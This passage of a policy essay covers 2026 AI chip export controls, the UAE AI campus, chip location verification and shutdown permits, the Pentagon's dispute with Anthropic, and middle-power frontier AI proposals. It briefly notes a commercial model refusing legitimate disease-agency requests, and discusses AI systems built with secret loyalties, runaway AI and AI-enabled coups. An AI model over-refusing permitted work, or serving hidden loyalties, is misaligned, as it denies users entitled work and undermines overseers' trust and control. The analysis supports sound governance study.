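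A broader replacement came only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule formally removes most of the diffusion rule and restricts renting chips remotely, which the old controls had allowed. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country, because the Commerce Department treated rented computing power like cloud software and did not count it as an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The department had already confirmed in May that selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary requires a licence, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), but Chinese companies could still rent them.

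The new rule controls the chips rather than remote access to them. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, so the owner has to keep following US law after the sale.

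It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts most sales to American-owned companies there if the seller reports them. Microsoft can therefore install chips in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

These controls can slow a Chinese developer's training runs and so delay the release of models like K3.1 Pro. They do not make models safer, because a company in an approved country can train whatever it likes on its chips without showing the results to a safety institute.

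### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE negotiated its way out of the middle tier. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt phase, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The National reported that Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated the full campus could run up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. That made it larger than any other major AI project announced by then.

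Very little of the UAE-US AI campus exists yet. In early December 2026, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the plan, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Khazna was only beginning to commission the buildings, so they were not yet in normal use.

G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase, Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

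The original terms favoured American companies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reported that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, of which G42 would keep 20 per cent and American companies would get the rest. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of one year's share under those terms. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that this is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre, so the two finished buildings could hold roughly twice as many. Only a "first batch" had reached G42 by summer 2026.

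The department made the sale conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish these requirements. The licences limited Chinese companies' remote access to the chips. G42 said it would run the chips under its own compliance system, which followed the department's guidelines.

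In July 2026 the United States dropped most of these controls for the UAE. It moved the country into a favoured group, mainly NATO members and other allies, and let the Emirati government, G42 and American companies in the UAE receive AI chips without a licence. The UAE is the only member of the group outside the international export-control agreements (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The security conditions attached to the licences lapsed as well. The November rule applies worldwide, so it should partly restore the limit on Chinese customers, but it does not replace the other conditions.

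The department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its investment in the United States as reasons for the change. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed instead to the 49 per cent stake that the royal behind G42 had bought in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The purchase makes it harder for other governments to believe that Washington judged the UAE purely on security, though it does not prove that the decision was corrupt.

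### Who could halt the campus

The Emirati government could shut down the campus more easily than anyone else, since it has authority over the land and the electricity supply, but it could not easily keep the campus running without American help.

Washington could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop serving customers there, much as it stopped foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. The UAE would still have the buildings and G42's chips, but would have to run an open-weight model on them. Emirati institutes publish some, such as the Falcon family, but none matches the best American models. Washington could also take away the UAE's new status and refuse it more chips. This would take longer to have an effect, because the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working until they failed or became too slow to compete.

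Iran could halt the UAE's data centre project by force. Its attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September. The UAE is now likely to spread the project's later phases across several sites, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a Straits Times article. It is considering building some of the sites underground and storing the most sensitive data inside mountains.

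### Whether the deal spreads capability or extends American control

At first the deal mostly extended American control. The UAE would have the world's largest AI campus outside the United States, but American companies would own most of the chips and operate the machines, and the US government would approve each batch of chips. The Middle East Institute supports such partnerships for that reason, arguing that the US can stay ahead of China by adding computing power in friendly countries.

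The July change gave much of that control away. In Just Security's view, G42 can now buy millions of chips and host frontier models without the earlier conditions, which would make the 20 per cent share far less important. The Commerce Department says the change is consistent with the 2025 framework, so the split may still apply. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the new status as recognition that the UAE is one of America's most trusted technology partners. The status comes close to assured access, but a later administration could reverse the regulation that grants it.

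The UAE may also have promised to give up some of its ownership. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly said that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors. The UAE would then host a huge data-centre industry without a controlling stake in the company that leads it.

The change also creates safety risks. Just Security warns that model weights may become harder to protect from theft because the US government can now see less of what happens in Gulf data centres. The deal also gives more computing power to a UAE company controlled by the official in charge of national security, with no published requirement for outside oversight of how he uses it. American control could have reduced the risk of theft, but none of the known conditions addressed abuse by the Emirati state.

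### Estimating where a chip is

The US export-control office cannot visit every data centre that buys American chips. "Location verification" would let it check some of them remotely, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key that its owner could not copy. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. If the round trip takes time $t$, the signal has had to cover the distance $d$ twice, so

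$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond.

Suppose a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most $300 \times 5 / 2 = 750$ km away. The nearest part of China is about 2,400 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 16 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the limit to 500 km. An inspector should still use the larger figure, because a smuggler could set up a faster radio link.

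The same reply would not rule out Iran, whose coast is only about 225 km from Abu Dhabi. To rule out Iran, the chip would have to reply within 1.5 milliseconds, including the time it takes to sign the number. Many chips that are in the right place would fail that test.

A slow reply to the server is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can also delay replies from nearby chips. Smugglers cannot remove the delay caused by distance, so they can make a distant chip look close only by extracting its key and putting it in a device near the server. They can also leave the chip disconnected, in which case the check shows only that it is missing.

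The test also does not show who is using a chip or what for. A Chinese company renting chips in Abu Dhabi would not change the result, because the chips would not move. To enforce the November rule, officials need customer records as well as chip locations.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination.

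The department could choose on-site inspections or statements from the companies as the mechanism, instead of a location signal. Rehman objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" inspections, because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. In late 2025, however, Nvidia said it was building optional monitoring software that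 can estimate a chip's location from network delays. The association's doubts look weaker for location checks than for harder tasks, such as stopping a skilled attacker from extracting a key.

By 8 December 2026 the House had added the bill and two others on chip exports to its annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass all three within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

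### China's questions about the H20

The most prominent objection to such checks came from China, before any were compulsory. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the limits on sales to China. In 2025 Washington suddenly required a licence for it and later reversed the decision, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Soon after the reversal, on 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely was mature.

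Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in switch would endanger everyone who used the chips, because hackers could find it too. He contrasted such a switch with phone-finding software, which owners know about and can turn off.

The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. Beijing was also urging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so it had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20. But the worry had some basis, because a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and its buyer has no practical way to confirm that they contain no backdoor. Buyers also have to consider what American law may later require of Nvidia.

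Checking a chip's location is technically very different from switching the chip off, and the passages of the Act that Rehman quotes call only for verification. But a location check becomes an off switch if the chip must pass it to keep working, or if the chip needs a new digital permit from the supplier every few weeks. A buyer who accepts the check has to trust that no later update will add such a condition, which even America's allies may find hard after the shutdown of Fable 5.

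### What a safety agreement would have to check

Governments might one day accept some of this intrusion to verify an agreement on AI safety. Suppose the United States, China and others agreed not to train models above a certain size without outside safety tests. Each would want evidence that the others were complying, since a state that trained in secret could gain a large lead.

Inspectors would first need to find large groups of chips. They might also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with the owner's account of the training run, without copying the whole model. The owner would still have to reveal a good deal about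 its methods, and a defence ministry might refuse to reveal anything.

The UAE has reason to keep the exact locations of its AI chips secret. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map that purported to show the Stargate site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. A database of every chip's exact position would help missile crews as much as inspectors. Rough location checks avoid much of that danger, because a limit of 750 km rules out China without revealing the building. But inspectors could not use them to rule out Iran or count the chips in a particular hall. Dispersed sites inside mountains would be safer from missiles but harder for inspectors to find and visit.

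These checks would miss many chips. Older chips may lack a suitable key, smuggled ones may stay offline, and Chinese-made ones would be covered only if their manufacturers built in the same features. Checking only new American exports would not be enough to verify that China was complying with an agreement.

### Whether shared control would satisfy buyers

Part of the objection is that only chips outside the United States would be checked. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, so it would leave out most of the world's AI compute, which is in the United States. That scope makes sense for a law against smuggling, but a safety agreement would have to cover American data centres above all, because the most capable models come from them. If foreign inspectors could check American chips in the same way, Beijing could no longer object that the checks served only Washington, though China would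 still have to let inspectors into its own data centres.

The two sides could also share the equipment by placing trusted servers in several countries under joint supervision, where every government could see the measurements. The buyer could inspect the software that sends replies and confirm that it sends nothing else. This would address much of the complaint about spying, but not the fear of a switch hidden in the chip. To ease that fear, Nvidia would have to show outside engineers far more of its designs than it does now, and it could reasonably worry that some of them would copy the designs.

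An off switch would be harder to share. A chip in Abu Dhabi might need a new permit every month, issued by any two of three parties: the UAE, the United States and a neutral body. Washington could not stop the chip alone, because the other two could renew the permit, and this would protect the UAE in a political quarrel. The UAE could still cut the power at any time. But if an AI system on those chips got out of control and the UAE refused to act, Washington would have to persuade the neutral body not to sign the next permit. Even then, the chips might run for weeks until the current one expired. A daily permit would allow a faster stop, but a fault in the permit system could then shut down hospitals within a day. Reber's objection also applies here, since hackers could attack a shared switch as well as a secret one.

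Brookings describes a looser form of reciprocity, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, materials and memory that the American industry needs, giving both sides a reason for restraint. It warns against using these supplies as a threat. The suppliers also remain exposed to American decisions. For example, a planned Japanese cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips would still depend on American law. The UAE has money and energy to offer, but Washington could replace those more easily than the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. Mutual dependence may discourage a cut-off, but it does not give anyone a way to check what is being trained in a data centre.

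Frazier's proposed access agreements would connect supply and inspection more directly by rewarding compliance with preferential access to chips. The UAE would have been a good place to try this. In 2025 it wanted chips badly enough to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, and Washington could have asked for independent safety inspections as well. Since July, the UAE has had the chips it wants without a licence, so Washington has much less to offer in return for inspections.

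## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

Several frontier developers are already subject to United States law. In early 2026 the country's defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted fuller control over one of them, Anthropic. The company would let the military use its Claude models for almost anything except lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed every lawful use, and when Anthropic refused, the government tried to exclude it from federal business and defence contracting. The main danger here is that whoever controls a powerful AI will abuse it, and owning more of the AI stack does not reduce that danger.

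### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) draws on contracts and emails from both sides. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited the two disputed uses, and the Pentagon had accepted those limits when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

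Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivery, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", according to Fortune (2026), because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. He refused on 26 February.

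### The penalties

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would stop a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

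More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, which the company estimated could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Yet the negotiations continued, and on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

### The government's case

The government's main argument is that letting a company forbid lawful military operations is undemocratic, because its executives would be making defence policy and voters cannot remove them. Elected officials and their appointees answer to voters, Congress and the courts. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto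 over lawful operations".

There is also a practical argument against the limits. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. During an attack, having to make that call could lead to deaths. The government's lawyer later warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Safeguards can also block legitimate work. In 2025 Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the US disease-control agency, and the company had to help fix the problem.

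Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in either use Anthropic forbids: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reports.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet dependable enough for this use, and that a mistake could be grave. As Claude's developer, Anthropic is in a good position to judge the model's reliability, and its judgment could change as models improve.

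Anthropic's main objection to surveillance was that AI makes new kinds of it possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought phone-location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. When people had to read such records, the labour limited how many citizens an agency could follow. A model could combine the records into profiles of almost everyone, and each step might be legal.

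The underlying dispute was over who would decide borderline cases. If the Pentagon wanted neither use, it is hard to see why it would not promise to avoid both. Fortune suggests that the two sides may have defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Anthropic said the last contract draft would have let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will". In practice, the government's own lawyers decide what is "lawful" until a court disagrees.

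The government is right that a company should not have the final say over military policy. But that entitles it only to buy from another supplier, not to punish a company for refusing. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the penalties on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. The law at issue in her court defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that openly arguing about contract terms is not sabotage.

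The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left its distrust of Anthropic, which officials had linked to the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech without first giving it a chance to respond. The Pentagon's own rules also required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief. Michael wrote the four-page assessment instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

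In a case under a 2018 procurement law, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused in April to suspend the exclusion because it did not want judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reports. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At a hearing in May, both judges in the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), a concern that applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead.

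Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. The California ruling prevents the Pentagon from imposing a blanket ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and prevents agencies from enforcing Trump's order against the company. Agencies can still end their contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way.

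On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

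In early October, iNews24 (2026), citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month later than planned. It said the delay arose because so many systems contained the model. The Pentagon has turned to Google, xAI and OpenAI.

### Claude, Maven and the war in Iran

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. One of the military's systems was Maven, run by the software company Palantir. Claude had been built into Maven to sort and analyse intelligence, and was reportedly still running there when the war began.

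Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have been checking targets at once, so the figure does not show how long each check took. But a person who has to approve a long list quickly may not catch many errors.

One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so these are still allegations. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

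No public evidence shows that Claude selected the school. In June Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, it had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). That is plausible, since Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models. Anthropic's two limits probably would not have prevented the strike. If a person approved the target, the attack was not autonomous, even if that person relied on poor information.

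### How AI could help a few people take power

Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs many soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They describe three conditions that would make a coup easier:

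- **Loyalty to one leader.** The head of a government, army or company replaces staff with AI systems that obey that person, even against the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone involved in building an AI system makes it secretly serve them. The loyalty could be hard to detect and could spread if the system helps to train its successors.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, hacking or designing weapons.

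The Pentagon dispute did not fully meet any of these conditions. A contract for all lawful uses removes one party that could object, but it does not make a model loyal to one person, because the law still binds whoever gives the orders. Exclusive access would be a greater concern if the government kept the strongest models for itself and a few approved organisations, as it briefly did with Mythos 5 under the June export order.

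The Pentagon raised a fear similar to the second condition when it told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect the company's moral views. Lin found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of this, but a dishonest employee at any supplier could try it, and so could an official who commissions a custom model. Independent testing of every military model would reduce that risk more than excluding one company.

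The coup scenario is still a forecast. Today's AI cannot replace an army, and even automated weapons need people to maintain and supply them. Opponents of a coup would also have AI. There is no evidence that anyone at the Pentagon was planning one. Mass surveillance is closer to what models can already do, because much of the work is reading and linking records. It could also help a government find its opponents before they organise. Anthropic's limit on surveillance is therefore more relevant at present to the danger Forethought describes than its limit on weapons.

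### Which checks make national control safer

The courts were quick to protect Anthropic at first, with Lin suspending the penalties 17 days after the company sued. But neither court had to decide whether the two disputed uses are legal. People under secret surveillance rarely know that they have grounds to sue. The Washington court was most reluctant to intervene in wartime, when a government may have the most reason to stretch its powers.

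Anthropic's limits brought the issue into public view before anyone had shown that the Pentagon was violating them. They are weak as a lasting safeguard because the company could not monitor compliance and the Pentagon could switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI is a rival.

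Having several suppliers makes losing one less disruptive, though even with rivals ready, the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. But competition also makes it easier to bypass a supplier that objects. Competition limits abuse only if the other suppliers insist on similar terms, or if separate institutions control the different systems. Employees can still object, as OpenAI and Google staff did by filing a brief supporting Anthropic, and AI companies cannot yet do without their staff.

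Legislation could answer both sides' main objections. If Congress set limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, elected representatives would decide what the limits were, and the rules would bind every supplier. Inspectors would also need access to records of how the military used its models, or nobody outside the military could tell whether it was following the rules.

Congress made little use of the oversight powers it already had. The law at issue in the California case required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that discussed none, and Congress did not ask for more. European governments that want national AI for defence would need to fill a similar gap in oversight, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

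## Proposals for a frontier model owned by several middle powers

If several governments owned a frontier model together, no foreign supplier could withdraw it, and each government could object to how the others used it. The Pentagon, by contrast, wanted to decide alone how it used Claude. Few middle powers could afford such a model on their own, so two proposals would have them pool money, chips and researchers. A third would have them use their combined economic power to stop anyone, including themselves, from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The US order that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 revived interest in all three proposals.

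### Pooled development

The Paris Peace Forum published its blueprint, whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, in November 2025, seven months before the cut-off. The blueprint argues that countries without a frontier developer have two bad options. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier's government can copy their data, hold back the best versions or cut them off. If they avoid those models, their companies and armed forces fall behind.

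The case for sharing a model is that training costs the same however many countries use the result, so ten governments can split the cost of training one model instead of each training their own. Serving the model costs more as more people use it, so each country can pay for its own users. The blueprint projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, but it gives no budget for the whole project.

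It doesn't name the members either. It addresses "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some computing power but could not stay at the frontier alone. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That count overstates the talent available to the coalition, because it includes people who left for California and whom the project would have to persuade to return.

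A few central sites would do most of the work. Member states would share the costs and licences and oversee the project, while appointed leaders could act without waiting for every state to agree. The blueprint commits the partnership to responsible development, which it presents partly as a way to attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private laboratories. But it doesn't require outside testing before a release or set a level of danger at which work must stop. It also leaves the founders to decide whether to publish the model's weights, although publication could not be undone.

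Computing power is the weakest part of the plan. The blueprint calls for the partnership to avoid renting foreign data centres, because their owners could cut it off, yet it assumes that American companies will keep selling the partnership chips. It also suggests that new methods could make up for a smaller budget, and cites DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came close to the frontier cheaply, but it promises more than a model close to the frontier.

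### A $500 billion last resort

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, normally advises against building a frontier model. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) urges middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their own economies and governments. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* warns that taking frontier AI seriously does not mean building one's own at all costs. Days after the June cut-off, however, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) set out what a serious attempt would take. He thinks an attempt makes sense only if the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and allies cannot rely on Washington for access.

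He puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, and stresses that his figures aim only at the right order of magnitude:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit domestic opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power to use before the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
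| Foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

The largest item would cover about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. The EU's five planned "gigafactories", with at least 100,000 AI chips each, would supply about a sixth of that number even if all five were used only for this project. Leicht's total is far above the blueprint's figures because the blueprint covers one training run and one cluster, while he also counts years of experiments and the AI agents that would write much of the laboratory's code. He expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion.

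The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea too, but doubts that they would join while they need American security guarantees. Members would make most of their contributions of money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form they could not take back if they left.

A company led by a small group of founders would run the project and absorb teams from firms such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the company, supported by a team like the British taskforce that became AISI.

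Leicht says little about safety. The czars would tell the company when its plans conflicted with firm government policy, which could include safety rules, but they would also tell governments when they were slowing the company down. The plan gives nobody the job of stopping a dangerous release. An outside testing body could do that job, but only if the founding agreement gave it access to the models and the power to block a release.

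The project could fail before training began if Washington refused to export the chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond by withholding goods that the American chip industry needs, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. He expects Nvidia, which depends on those supplies and wants more customers, to lobby Washington for the coalition. But the threat works only while every member is willing to carry it out, and Washington could offer one of them data centres and guaranteed access in return for leaving. The coalition could add memory chips to the threat only if East Asian countries joined, and Leicht doubts that they would.

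He concludes that, in practice, no government will pay for the project. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls the essay the best on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing.

Leicht thinks a project that stays months behind the frontier would fail to serve its purpose, because countries can buy something better if access to foreign models remains open, and a second-best model will not protect them if it closes. The blueprint, by contrast, counts trained staff, good data and better public services as gains even if the project never catches up.

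The blueprint is right that even a weaker model would be a useful backup in a long cut-off, but anyone with enough hardware can now use Kimi K3.1 Pro for that. A half-successful project would have to offer something that a free Chinese model does not, such as known training data or tested safeguards.

### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to press for a halt instead. They reason that a middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop the superpowers by itself. It can ally with one of them and hope the winner respects its independence, but that would not prevent the winner from losing control of its AI. A binding agreement among many countries would give it another choice.

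The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The countries in Leicht's coalition, including the three he expects to stay out, would meet the economic threshold but have only about 9 per cent of the world's people, so the agreement would also need India, or about four more countries the size of Brazil or Nigeria.

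Members would restrict sales of AI hardware and software to non-members, and purchases of AI services from them. If a non-member crossed agreed limits on AI research, all members would escalate penalties together, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right to self-defence. Acting together would make the penalties predictable and spread any retaliation across the members. Conjecture and ControlAI hope that staying outside would become so damaging that one superpower would eventually join to isolate the other, which would then have to join too.

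The plan has no budget. Members would pay through lost trade, worse AI services and American or Chinese retaliation.

This plan's sole purpose is to prevent catastrophe, so its safety provisions are much more detailed than those of the joint projects. Its rules for checking compliance would resemble those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for a halt led by the United States and China. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt can work without every country if the participating countries control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers make some of the machines essential to chip production, but American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A coalition without the United States could restrict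 future supplies, but American developers could keep training on the chips they already had.

Keeping the members together would be the hardest part. Leicht praises the plan's honesty about what a halt would take, but objects that it has no way out once begun and would give members a strong incentive to defect. One of its drafters has accepted that the first version did not address the risk of Washington pressuring members one at a time, and suggested heavy penalties for leaving. Conjecture and ControlAI also concede that a superpower close to superintelligence might endure isolation for a chance at lasting dominance. Members could then only threaten force against countries that have nuclear weapons.

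*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that superpowers could agree to stop. It uses game theory to show that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, depending on the state's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the outcome is, but it finds that the room for such an agreement currently looks limited.

A government could not pursue both a halt and a joint frontier project for long. The halt's limits on research would apply to a European and Canadian laboratory as much as to OpenAI, and both plans rely on the same threat to withhold chipmaking supplies.

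### What governments have paid for

The EU has funded computing power that a joint project could use. The Paris Peace Forum values the EU's public "AI factories" and planned gigafactories at more than €20 billion, and the German supercomputer Jupiter already runs 24,000 graphics processors. Chatham House puts the EU's spending on AI factories at about 5 per cent of the $500 billion planned for the American Stargate project. Researchers and companies use these machines for many purposes, so the money is not a commitment to a shared frontier model. The EU's sovereignty bill comes closer, because it would support frontier projects that at least three member states run together, but it is not yet law.

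In a speech at Davos in early 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to work together. A policy adviser said at a meeting in Ottawa in June that the speech had led to little, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

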